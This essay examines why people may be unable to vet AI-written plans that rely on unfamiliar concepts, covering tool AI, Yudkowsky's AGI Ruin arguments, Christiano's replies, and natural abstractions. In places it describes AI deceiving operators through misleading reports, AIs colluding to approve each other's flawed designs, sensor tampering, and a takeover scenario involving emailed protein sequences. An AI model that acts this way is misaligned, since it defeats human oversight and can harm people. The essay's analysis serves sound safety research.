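# AI plans that rely on concepts or mechanisms humans lack the vocabulary to judge

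## Plans that rest on concepts their reviewers lack

Vetting is the examination of a proposed plan before anyone carries it out, to decide whether to approve it. Ethics boards vet drug trials, and city engineers vet bridges. In work on AI safety, usually an AI system writes the plan and a person, the operator, must approve or reject it before the AI or anyone else acts on it. A plan here is any description of steps that should bring about some outcome, from a recipe for a vaccine to a design for a factory. Vetting becomes difficult when the plan works through a mechanism the operator has never heard of, or when its steps refer to things the operator has no word for.

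An ontology is the set of things and categories in which a mind or a model describes the world. An accountant's ontology includes debts and assets, and a chemist's includes molecules. A world-model is the internal description that a person or an AI uses to predict what will happen. Someone who pulls a hand back from a hot kettle has a world-model that includes kettles and burns. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs made up of very large arrays of numbers, which a training process adjusts gradually until the outputs are right or close enough. An internal representation is a pattern of numbers in the network that stands for something it is processing. These patterns come from training, and nobody writes a concept such as "kettle" into the network by hand. Training favours patterns that help produce the right output, but it does not guarantee that they match the categories people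 use.

An AI that acts on its own can do harm before anyone notices. Vetting is meant to prevent this by having the AI only propose plans, which people read and approve only if they are good, so that the AI affects the world only through human decisions. A version of this idea was at the centre of a 2012 debate about "tool AI", software that gives advice and takes no action. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Safe plan identification and verification* splits the job into parts for what he calls a Task AGI, an artificial general intelligence (software with roughly the range of a human mind) that carries out limited tasks on request. The AGI has to recognise the outcomes in which it has done the task and find an acceptable plan for reaching one of them without bad side effects. The user has to be able to verify, through a series of further questions, that the plan is acceptable.

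*Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, an article on Arbital, the online AI alignment reference that Yudkowsky helped to start, gives the example of an AI whose task is to paint cars pink. The AI should ask its user before it tries to develop any new technology for the job or takes over any new resources. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* warns that such checks bring standard difficulties, since the AI has to choose what to ask about and must not manipulate the person who answers. Even if the AI gets both right and asks honestly about a new technology, with a complete blueprint attached, the user may still have no way to answer.

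### The air conditioner

A person in the tenth century is asked how people might cool their houses a thousand years later. This person knows the problem well, along with some decent solutions, such as building somewhere cooler, diverting a stream through the living room, or using ice. According to Live Science's *Who Invented the Refrigerator?*, the Chinese cut and stored ice around 1000 BC, and some 500 years later Egyptians and Indians had learned to make it by leaving earthenware pots out on cold nights. A clever person with time to think could improve on all of these methods but would still not come up with an air conditioner.

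A reviewer handed the exact blueprint for an air conditioner would see a sealed loop of pipe with a fluid inside, a compressor with a motor, a coil outside the house, a valve, and another coil indoors. How It Works' *How do refrigerators work?* describes the same cycle in a kitchen fridge. The compressor squeezes the refrigerant vapour, which heats it. The hot vapour passes through the outer coil, loses heat to its surroundings and condenses into a high-pressure liquid. The liquid then goes through the valve into a region of low pressure, where it evaporates and absorbs heat from whatever is nearby, such as the milk in a fridge or the air in a room.

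The tenth-century reader can trace every pipe in the drawing and will find nothing cold in it. There is no ice and no stream. Until somebody explains how pressure relates to temperature, and how electricity can drive the compressor, the reader has no reason to expect a cooler house from this object. (If anything, a large machine that somehow runs all day might suggest a warmer one.)

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* sets the story in the eleventh century and adds the important condition that the reader sees the sketch, but nobody runs the machine or explains how it works. A person who spent an hour in a room with the air conditioner running could tell whether it cools, but vetting by definition happens before anyone runs it.

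The example illustrates strong cognitive uncontainability, an agent's ability to find strategies that people would not expect to work, even if they saw them, unless they also learned some background facts. If *s* is the strategy, *K* is everything the reviewer knows, and *F* is the missing background, then P(*s* works | *K*) is low, while P(*s* works | *K* and *F*) is high.

Relying on concepts that reviewers lack is a stronger condition than being hard to predict. Anyone who could foresee every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play at least as well by making the same moves, so weaker players cannot foresee them all. Arbital calls this Vingean unpredictability, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. But the moves are still chess moves, and a good player who sees the whole winning line afterwards can often follow it to the mate. Even a program that is less competent than a person overall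 can surprise people by searching possibilities that they find hard to search.

The definition is about whether a plan will work, but an operator mostly wants to know whether it is safe. Not understanding the mechanism undermines both judgements. For example, a reader who can't explain why an air conditioner should cool the house also can't say what would happen to the people asleep inside if a pipe leaked. The operator can always refuse every plan of this kind, but that means giving up useful ones like the air conditioner.

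There are two reasons to expect an AI far more capable than people to come up with such strategies often. The first is that some domains are complicated and poorly understood. Human psychology is the standard example, since many of its pathways are unknown and the ways people have already found to exploit it were often surprising. The second is historical. People in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both were the same species, and it would be quite a coincidence if the present generation were the first to know the true laws of the universe in full. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the twentieth century's knowledge of thermodynamics came from a long run of experiments as well as from thought, and an AI that has only thought has not run the equivalent experiments.

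Some domains, by contrast, seem thoroughly known. Chemists have observed the rules of chemistry with great precision and know how they arise from the dynamics of molecules, so they can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle that so large a universe shows no sign of other civilisations, is weak, indirect evidence against surprises as large as faster-than-light travel. If such travel were possible, the absence of visitors would be even harder to explain.

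Some domains are too small for any agent to be strongly uncontainable in them. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because people can play tic-tac-toe perfectly too. So no agent is strongly uncontainable everywhere, and the term always needs a domain attached. Arbital adds the caveat that the computer playing tic-tac-toe is in the real world. An agent that could use its own transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent would have options outside the game. The same caveat applies to the lead and gold example, because confidence about chemistry covers only plans that stay within chemistry, and an AI that wants gold could also persuade someone to hand it over.

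### What kind of thing is missing

The definition leaves open what *F* is, and the remedy depends on the answer.

Sometimes *F* is a fact that the reviewer's existing words can state. For example, air heats up when it is squeezed and cools when it expands. The science website Explain that Stuff illustrates this with a bicycle tyre and an aerosol can. Inflating a tyre in one place and deflating it in another moves a little heat between them, and an aerosol sprayed on a hand feels very cold, partly because some of the liquid turns into gas. People in the tenth century had neither object, but they had bellows, knew how wet skin feels on a windy day, and had the words to describe the fact. The operator needs only a sentence and a demonstration to fill in a missing fact of this sort. The demonstration is worth insisting on because the sentence comes from the AI whose plan is under review.

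That much may make the air conditioner believable. But to judge how large it must be or how much it will warm the yard outside, the reader needs the concept of heat as distinct from temperature, which people in the tenth century did not have. Temperature is how hot a body is, while heat is energy that passes from one body to another, sometimes in large amounts without any change in temperature. In their textbook *Physics*, Semat and Katz (1958) date the clear separation of the two to around 1750 or later. Before then, people thought that bodies at equal temperatures contained equal amounts of heat. The Scottish chemist Joseph Black was the first to distinguish the two ideas clearly.

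Black's observation from the 1760s, which the teaching site Visionlearning describes, shows why a plan might rely on a concept its reviewers lack. Melting ice absorbs heat, but its temperature does not change until all of it has melted. This is close to a contradiction for someone who does not distinguish heat from temperature. Air conditioners rely on the same kind of effect, using a refrigerant that evaporates instead of ice that melts.

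A missing concept usually takes more than a sentence to teach, and the teaching can be slow. Some two and a half centuries after Black distinguished heat from temperature, Wiser (2012) was still devising computer models to correct misconceptions about them among students who had grown up around thermometers and fridges. But the learner does not have to get everything right. Black's distinction was sound even though he wrongly believed that heat was a form of matter, later called caloric. An operator might likewise learn enough of an AI's concept to judge a plan while holding a mistaken theory of what the concept refers to.

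The line between a missing fact and a missing concept is blurry, and philosophers of science disagree about where to draw it. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that the concept "temperature" kept its identity and meaning through two radical changes in theory, even as those changes revealed new characteristics and allowed new definitions. If he is right, some apparently new concepts are old ones that people have learned more about, which would be mildly good news for operators.

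No amount of teaching will get a chimpanzee to understand why an air conditioner cools a room. The philosopher Colin McGinn named this condition cognitive closure in 1989. A mind is closed to a property or theory when it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. In his examples, a monkey may grasp things that a rat cannot, and people may grasp things that a monkey cannot. An AI might likewise grasp things that people cannot.

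The claim that people are cognitively closed to some mechanism is a strong one, though. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) sets out three conditions for it. First, the obstacle must lie in the human mind. The edge of the visible universe doesn't qualify, because it would limit what any mind could observe. Second, the obstacle must hold in principle, which is how Noam Chomsky distinguishes "mysteries" from "problems" that are merely unsolved. Third, it must be complete, so that people cannot reach any true theory of the mechanism.

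Vlerick and Boudry then distinguish two ways people can fail to understand something. They may be unable to produce the true theory of it, or they may have the theory but be unable to grasp it intuitively. Physicists, for example, use Schrödinger's equation to describe subatomic particles accurately, but the idea of a particle in two places at once remains strange. On Vlerick and Boudry's reading, McGinn's arguments show at most that certain theories resist intuition, though they add that they have not ruled out that some things are closed to human minds. The distinction is useful for vetting because an operator who can calculate what a plan will do may not need to grasp the plan intuitively.

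It is disputed whether any mechanism is as far beyond human understanding as an air conditioner is beyond a chimpanzee's. The physicist David Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that none is. He says that all thinking is a form of computation, and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate the computations of any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI can, within limits of speed and memory that technology can equalise.

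Critics argue that human understanding has limits. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader objects that true universality needs infinite memory, which no human has, so limited memory would also limit which theories a person can entertain. Another reader accepts that a person could do the computation but denies that this amounts to understanding. With unlimited time and paper, this reader could probably work out a value of the Ackermann function, whose outputs grow extremely fast, but would be no closer to fitting the result into a picture of the world. Deutsch's interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast cited a national literacy survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans fell into the lowest level, which the interviewer described as being unable to do things like total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether these people could explain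 quantum computing.

None of this refutes Deutsch on what is possible in principle. But speed and memory are large exceptions when an operator has only days to approve or reject a plan. If understanding the plan would take a few thousand years and extensive notes, the operator is in the chimpanzee's position for this decision.

There are five main answers to the problem, and a person can consistently hold more than one of them:

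- Vetting must fail for plans powerful enough to matter, because operators cannot tell from such a plan whether it is safe.
- People and machines can share concepts, so operators can read an AI's plans or learn to.
- Operators can leave the mechanism alone and judge the consequences, such as whether the house ends up cool and the people in it well.
- An AI should offer only legible plans, meaning plans whose steps the reviewers can follow in terms they have.
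- Tests or formal proofs can justify approving a mechanism that nobody understands, an option that AI-written mathematics made concrete in 2026.

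## The case that powerful plans cannot be vetted

### A tool that only shows its plans

The case against vetting is easiest to understand by starting with a proposal to rely on it. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed Yudkowsky's research group, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He objected that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

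Karnofsky's model of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can ignore it or change a setting. In his scheme, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action *A* would most increase some quantity *P*, given a fixed data set *D*. The agent then carries out *A*, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what *A* is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions scored well. The tool's instructions don't reward it for getting *A* carried out, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery. The tool might still misinterpret the question and rank the wrong action first.

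*Tools versus agents*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates the distinction with an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. If the AI were a tool, a person would read both plans and choose between them.

That choice is easy because each plan is a short sentence in ordinary words. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky asked how the tool would produce such a sentence. Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a few lines of code, ending with an instruction to report the leading action. Yudkowsky listed four parts of the sketch that nobody had explained: how the program works out what the user wants, how it predicts what actions will do, how it finds a plan without examining every possible one, and how it explains the plan to the user.

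He gave two examples of why explanation is difficult. In the first, Deep Blue tells a player to move a pawn or lose the game. The player asks why, and the true answer is a search tree of billions of possible move sequences, each ending in a position scored by a formula. In the second, an AI says that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. The user asks why, but people cannot verify for themselves even that the protein will fold into the shape the AI predicts, let alone that it will cure anything.

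The examples are hard to vet for different reasons. A chess player can follow any single branch of Deep Blue's tree, but there are too many branches to check. The DNA sequence might fit on one page, but a reader could study it for a year and be no closer to seeing the shape of the protein. A good summary could help the chess player a lot, but the reader of the DNA sequence would have to take it on trust.

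Yudkowsky went on to say that a user who has had to take a dozen answers on faith will want to add understandability to the AI's goal. The program then needs some measure of how well it explains a plan, and the obvious measures all reward something unwanted. Suppose it scores well when the user's beliefs about the plan turn out to be accurate. In the LessWrong discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a commenter, Viliam_Bur, had described what might follow. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI predicts that the patient will respond with suicide if told that there is none and that death is certain and near, so it gives that answer. The patient's death gets rid of the disease without any spending on treatment, and it makes the report accurate. Viliam_Bur argued that the AI was no longer looking for the cheapest option alone,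 but for the cheapest combination of an option and a way of reporting it, so the report became another means of lowering the cost.

Other measures do no better. If the AI scores well whenever the outcome is good, it may tell the user something false to bring about what it counts as a good outcome. If it scores well when the user is happy, it has a reason to talk the user into taking drugs. Yudkowsky did not claim that any one of these failures was certain. He also admitted he had made little progress in defining precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestions.

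All of these failures require the program to choose its report by the effect on the reader, which Karnofsky's tool does not do. But it is hard to see how a general planner could avoid it. The programmers of Google Maps could decide in advance that a route summary contains a line on a map, a distance and a time, but nobody can do the same for an arbitrary plan. Suppose, as Yudkowsky did in the discussion that followed, that two plans would each get someone's grandmother out of a burning house, but one of them destroys her music collection. A useful summary mentions the music, so the program needs some model of what the user cares about. It can't list every effect, because any action has far more effects than a person could read. The process that chooses which effects to mention would have to be quite intelligent, so the operator would need to check that process as well as the plan.

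Karnofsky answered that software developers had dealt with this difficulty many times. He would not understand a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but he can get what he needs to know from the map on the screen.

Chatbots have since strengthened Karnofsky's position in one way, because they describe plans of almost any kind in plain words, which is much more than Google Maps could do. But their developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. This weakens his position, because the training selects reports by their effect on the reader, and his design had left out that kind of selection.

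Even if a tool AI worked as intended, people might not keep using it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that AIs free to act will be more intelligent and more economically competitive, so people who use them will outcompete people who insist on reading a plan before acting on it.

### Three premises

Ten years later Yudkowsky put the argument in a more general form. His *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which MIRI publishes on its website, gives more than forty numbered reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Points 29, 30 and 33 together make a case against vetting:

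1. An AGI's outputs take effect through the real world, a huge domain that people only partly understand. So people cannot inspect an output and determine whether its consequences will be good.
2. Any output powerful enough to save the world depends on things that the AGI has worked out and people don't know. So there is no such output that people can check before they use it.
3. An AGI's thoughts are not built from the concepts people use. So they would not translate well into human thinking, even if people could see past the numbers inside the network.

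If all three are true, an operator cannot judge a powerful plan from its text, from human knowledge of the world, or from the reasoning that produced it.

"Save the world" here means performing a pivotal act, a task large enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky believes somebody must use an early AGI to do this, because once one group can build a dangerous AGI, others soon will. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. He doesn't advocate this, but uses it as a rough gauge of the power required. If people already knew how to perform such an act, they wouldn't need the AGI. The AGI must therefore have at least one piece of information they lack, namely that a certain sequence of actions leads to the result they want.

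He also argues that nobody could guarantee to foresee all the effects of a plan by an equally intelligent person who was trying to fool them. If people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plans, he concludes, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that domain.

Yudkowsky thinks people might well overcome the difficulties on his list if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he expects the first serious failure with a dangerous AGI to kill everyone, leaving no chance to learn from it.

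In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the wider case to a general audience in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. Ignorance of what happens inside the machine is still central to their argument. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) reports their charge that AI companies build software they don't understand, using methods closer to alchemy than science. A review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven, saying it depended on three questions the book had not settled: how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with other goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman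 AI exists.

### The opaque world

Few people would dispute that the world is too complicated for anyone to predict a plan's consequences just by reading it, and this is also true of plans that people make. Nobody can tell from a new drug's formula whether it will help patients, so researchers test it on a few people and then on more before regulators approve it. The premise therefore shows only that inspection isn't enough to vet a plan. Concluding that plans can't be vetted at all also requires assuming that nobody can safely try them on a small scale, as Yudkowsky does in his claim about the first serious failure. That assumption is plausible for burning all GPUs but much less plausible for most of what people would want from an AI.

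Eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, commented on the whole list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). Their comments were unsigned and gave their own opinions, not the company's. One strongly agreed with point 29 and thought it especially important when consequences are hard to observe or trace to a cause, which this person believed was usual in many important domains. Another mostly agreed, but suggested that people might be able to evaluate the AI's reasoning instead of the consequences. This would help only if the reasoning used concepts the reviewers understood.

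### Whether checking is easier than finding

Point 30 moves too quickly from "people did not know this" to "people cannot check this". Yudkowsky's own *Reply* contains a counterexample, though he used it to show how hard planning is. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position of the Rubik's Cube needs at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20 moves or fewer. Anyone can check one of that program's solutions by turning a cube. So the premise also depends on the claim that pivotal plans are more like the DNA sequence than the cube.

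Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks that this claim is probably wrong and that Yudkowsky is clearly overconfident about it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he appeals to experience in research and development, where "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". For example, a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one. Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains the observations far more easily than they could have invented it. Someone who couldn't design a graphics chip can find out whether one works by running programs on it.

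The last example is less useful to an operator, who has only drawings and no working machine to test, like the tenth-century reader of the air conditioner design. Checking the drawings is probably still easier than making them, but by a smaller margin.

The researcher John Wentworth thinks that a great deal depends on this disagreement. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that if he came to believe that checking solutions is generally easy, most of his other views on AI would end up matching Christiano's. (Not everyone accepts this as a fair account of what Christiano believes.)

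One objection to Christiano is that in many fields most of the difficulty lies in knowing which questions to ask, and this takes the same expertise as doing the work. A customer who pays a contractor to write part of an app can see whether it runs, but may never think to ask whether another programmer could modify the code later or whether it has a security hole. Some programs can check code against a formal specification, but writing the specification is often about as much work as writing the code.

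The intuition that checking is easy may also come from an unrepresentative sample. The discussion of Wentworth's post turned to NP, roughly the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are far harder to solve than to check, although nobody has proved it. But a problem belongs to NP only if its proposed answers can be checked quickly. People who have spent years on such problems will naturally feel that checking is easy, but that experience is not evidence about a plan to reorganise an economy, for which there may be no quick check.

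Even honest mistakes can survive expert review for a long time. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the flaw for eleven years. A deceptive AI could make a flaw harder to find by putting it where its operators were least likely to look.

Christiano would have developers search for an AI that raises compelling objections to another AI's proposals. The operator would then need only to judge the objection, which should be easier than spotting the flaw unaided. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced AIs to collude instead. In his example, an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks designs by an AI that secretly wants staples, and lets them through in return for half the universe. Christiano replies that using AIs to check each other need not depend on what they want, because the training process can select for AIs that compete hard.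 This is a reasonable answer for behaviour during training, but it is less clear that an AI selected this way would keep competing once it had a real chance to gain from cooperating.

Much of this dispute is about whether checking a plan is easier than finding one, but an operator needs to be able to finish checking in the time available. If people would need a thousand years to find a plan and fifty years to check it, checking would be much easier than finding, but still too slow for an operator who has to decide within a week. So a lot depends on how much people can achieve with AIs whose work they can still check.

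Christiano expects AIs to speed up alignment research considerably before they become catastrophically dangerous, by generating ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. In his view, no single act would have to be pivotal. Yudkowsky had already argued in *AGI Ruin* that nobody has named a use of AI that is weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop the next group from destroying the world. The argument has now moved from vetting to how fast AI will improve and whether governments and companies can cooperate, which was also the last of the questions the Lawfare reviewer found unsettled.

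The DeepMind team divided along similar lines. It listed point 30 among the most controversial on Yudkowsky's list. The two members who commented on the point both disagreed with it, one because checking is easier than finding and the other because of the idea of a pivotal act. Yet the team largely agreed with point 28, that a powerful AI searches options people cannot foresee, and with point 36, in which Yudkowsky uses the air conditioner to argue that people cannot reliably contain an AI. These positions are consistent, since a person may be able to check a plan they could not have foreseen. But members often agreed with a statement while doubting that it made AGI much riskier, and some rated short summaries instead of the original points.

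### What became of the protein

In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins from their sequences, often about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. An operator who receives a DNA sequence from an AI can now quickly check the shape the AI claims by having a separate program predict it. Laboratories can also make the protein and determine its structure by methods such as X-ray crystallography, as they already could for many proteins in 2012, when Yudkowsky wrote that people could not verify the folding for themselves. He was right that people cannot verify it just by looking at the sequence, but his example did not show that the claim was uncheckable.

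People still don't understand the plan, though. Biologists trust AlphaFold, a neural network, because its predictions have matched measured protein structures, but they can't follow the calculation behind a particular prediction. That record is a weaker guide to proteins unlike any in its training data, and an AI's new cure for cancer might well involve such a protein.

The protein's shape was also the easiest part of the claim to check. Finding out whether the protein cures cancer, and what else it does in the body, requires tests in cell cultures, animals and eventually patients. These tests can take years, and they are better at finding harms that somebody thought to look for.

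Yudkowsky counts AlphaFold 2 as evidence for his side. *AGI Ruin* notes that critics now ask less often how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers. In the takeover he imagines, an AGI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins, then gets an unwitting person to mix the proteins. AlphaFold 2 helps an operator check a protein, but it also removes a reason to doubt that an AI could design a dangerous one.

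### Alien concepts

The case against vetting could hold without point 33, because a plan that uses only familiar concepts can still rely on facts humans don't know. But if point 33 is false, operators can get around their ignorance of the world by examining the AI's reasoning.

Yudkowsky asserts the point more than he argues for it. He writes that nobody knows what GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is thinking, partly because its numbers are unreadable and partly because what they encode is "very likely, incredibly alien". If nobody knows what the model is thinking, that seems a good reason to be less sure that its thoughts are alien.

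Christiano says that the question is very unclear and that Yudkowsky is wildly overconfident. AIs might learn much of how to think by predicting what people write, even if language captures human thought poorly. Most of their scientific knowledge might come from explicit hypotheses and experiments, a process human scientists would recognise. Because AIs are fast and cheap, they could transform the world well before they understand much of it better than people do.

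He concedes, though, that human-style science, even when AIs do it, may turn out to be a less efficient way to model the world than training opaque networks. In that case AIs may inevitably understand things that people don't, even if the AIs are trying to help. He also allows that an AI might tamper with the sensors people rely on by exploiting facts so unfamiliar that nobody would recognise the tampering, even after studying the proposed actions for a very long time. That would be a strongly uncontainable plan, so Yudkowsky's best-known critic on the question of checking agrees with him that such plans are possible. They disagree about how soon such plans will appear and how much people can do before then.

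The DeepMind team also listed point 33 among the most controversial. Of the members who commented, one agreed, but only for highly intelligent AIs. Another said it would depend on the details of the AI, and a third said that what little we know about how neural networks work is ambiguous. The one who disagreed thought the natural abstraction hypothesis is probably true. According to this hypothesis, very different minds that study the same world tend to arrive at the same concepts.

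## The case that people and machines can share concepts

The DeepMind researcher who doubted that an AI's concepts would be alien was relying on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth developed. Wentworth expects different minds to converge on similar concepts because the world largely determines which concepts are useful. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he traces most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky to this question and gives Yudkowsky about a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being right. If the hypothesis is true, an operator who looks into an AI's reasoning should find much of it familiar.

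### Information that survives at a distance

An abstraction throws away most of the information about a thing and keeps what matters for predicting its effects. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong review of the idea, gives the example of a gear. The gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting its effect on the rest of the machine requires only its angle of rotation.

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) uses a tree as an example. The exact position of each molecule in the trunk makes no difference to someone standing across the field, because the random motion of the air in between hides it. Other facts about the tree, such as its height, can still be observed from there. A concept is a natural abstraction if it sums up everything about a thing that matters far away, and if the exact meaning of "far away" makes little difference. An earlier post, *What is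 Abstraction?*, describes natural abstractions as "a property of the territory", meaning they belong to the world and not to whoever is describing it.

A mind with unlimited capacity would not need the concept of a tree, because it could predict a forest perfectly by simulating every molecule. The simulation would include the trees, but nothing in it would mark them as trees. Real networks can't process that much information, so Wentworth expects them to use summaries. Natural abstractions are the summaries that let a network predict distant things with little computation. He points out that researchers have found networks in which a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, responds to trees. Developers had trained these networks only to predict, and the same thing happens across a fair range of designs and data sets.

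The argument depends on that limit in capacity. *Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates this with a game in which a program must make the top half of an image black and the bottom half white. Suppose developers train two systems to play it and penalise only one of them for writing long programs. The penalty favours sorting the pixels into "top half" and "bottom half", while the other system could use a separate instruction for every pixel. Wentworth can accept this, since he never claimed that a mind able to hold all those instructions would need the categories. But it means that a very large AI may need human-sized summaries less than a small one does.

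Image-recognition networks provide evidence on both sides. One neuron in CLIP, an OpenAI network that connects pictures with text, responds to photographs of Spider-Man, sketches of him and the written word "spider". People also group these together, though their pixels have almost nothing in common. But many networks trained on labelled photographs rely more on texture than on shape, while people rely more on shape. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* attributes this difference to training on still photographs. People evolved among moving things, and noticing the shape of a leaping tiger before the texture of its fur helped them survive.

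Adversarial examples are harder to explain away. These are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a network gets the label wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* described training networks on images whose only useful features were fragile ones that such alterations can change and that mean nothing to people. The networks still did well on a separate set of test images, and the same training images worked for networks of other designs. So machines can converge on features that people don't share. The LessWrong review argues that the training data is at fault, not the hypothesis, but accepts that more data of the same kind would not entirely fix the problem.

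People don't share all their concepts with one another. Polynesian sailors, for example, navigated with concepts that a modern sailor would have a hard time following. Since two human minds are far more alike than a human mind and an AI, such differences are a problem for the strong version of the hypothesis, which claims that people and AIs will both reach one natural set of concepts. The weaker version avoids this problem because it claims only that the useful concepts are few enough for an AI that searches widely to have a good chance of finding the ones people use. John Maxwell, whom the review cites, suggests separating the two versions.

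In a reply to the review, Wentworth gave the example of snow. People who have never seen snow probably have no concept of it, but they immediately recognise it as a thing when someone takes them to a snowy place. He expects that people will likewise be able to recognise and use most concepts that only AIs have once they encounter them, at least until AI hardware is so large that some abstractions can't fit in a human brain. This would be good news for operators, but people learn about snow by standing in it, while the tenth-century reader of the air conditioner blueprint has only a drawing.

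### Natural latents

The hypothesis is hard to prove because it is a prediction about minds in general. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a narrower result in *Natural Latents*, which establishes when one agent can be sure that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's world-model.

Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each of them explains these observations with a latent, a variable that nobody observes directly. Alice's latent is *A* and Bob's is *B*, and the two may look nothing alike. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about what they observe:

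P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Alice's model) = P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Bob's model)

They can disagree about everything else. The theorem also assumes that each latent satisfies a condition called mediation, which means that it accounts for the whole connection between the two observations. For Alice's latent this is:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *A*) = P(*X*₁ | *A*) × P(*X*₂ | *A*)

Once someone knows *A*, learning *X*₁ tells them nothing more about *X*₂. The other condition, redundancy, requires that either observation alone be enough to work out the latent:

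*A* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are whatever calculations recover *A* from each part. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. If Alice's latent *A* is natural and Bob's latent *B* satisfies mediation, then *A* is a function of *B*, so anyone who knew the value of *B* could in principle calculate *A*.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. By mediation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given *B*, so anything calculated from *X*₁ is independent of anything calculated from *X*₂. But *A* can be calculated from either one, so *A* must be independent of itself given *B*. Only a constant can be independent of itself, so *B* determines *A*.

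Wentworth and Lorell also show that no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. The rules allow Bob to use *X*₁ itself as his latent, and then Alice's latent is a function of his only if she can recover it from *X*₁ alone. Bob could also use *X*₂, so Alice's latent must be redundant, meaning that she can recover it from either variable alone.

Take 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Let *X*₁ be the first 500 flips and *X*₂ the last 500. Once someone knows the bias, seeing the first half doesn't help them predict the second, so the bias satisfies mediation. Someone who sees only one half can estimate the bias from the share of heads, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 0.02. The two halves might give estimates of 0.69 and 0.71, which are nearly the same, so the bias approximately passes the redundancy test.

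The result of flip 17, which is in the first half, fails both tests. Somebody who studied every flip in the second half could do no better than guess heads and be right 70 per cent of the time. The result also fails mediation, because knowing one flip leaves the two halves connected through the unknown bias.

Suppose Bob describes the coin by its log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of heads divided by the chance of tails, which is about 0.85 for this coin. Alice can convert that to a 0.7 chance of heads with a line of algebra. If Bob has instead memorised the first 500 flips and has no notion of bias, she can closely estimate the chance of heads by counting the heads in his list. But she can't work out the result of a particular flip, such as flip 17, from the log-odds alone.

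The theorem tolerates small errors of this kind. Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and repeats the exercise. The second batch leaves her, on average, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first (a fair coin flip is 1 bit). Most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner. Both examples use large batches because a single flip gives very little information about the bias.

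Temperature works much like the bias of the coin. In a gas at equilibrium, someone can measure nearly the same temperature in any reasonably large pocket, and once they know it, they can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one pocket from those in a distant one. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the two conditions to check whether a concept is likely to survive into later theories. This would fit Norsen's view that "temperature" has already done so.

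### Where the guarantee stops

Some collections of observations have no natural latent, even an approximate one. A concept that fails the conditions may still be translatable. For example, flip 17 fails them but is easy to describe in English. The failure only means that Alice can't count on every possible Bob keeping track of it. This still matters to an operator, because the danger in a plan may lie in a single detail, such as one weak bolt, that leaves no trace anywhere else.

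The assumption about predictions rules out more. People consult a powerful AI because it can predict things they can't. The tenth-century reader and the designer of the air conditioner may agree about ice and streams, but they disagree about whether the house will be cool after the machine has run for an hour. The theorem covers only observations on which they agree. The reader also fails the mediation condition, because nothing in the reader's world-model explains why a running compressor and a cool room go together.

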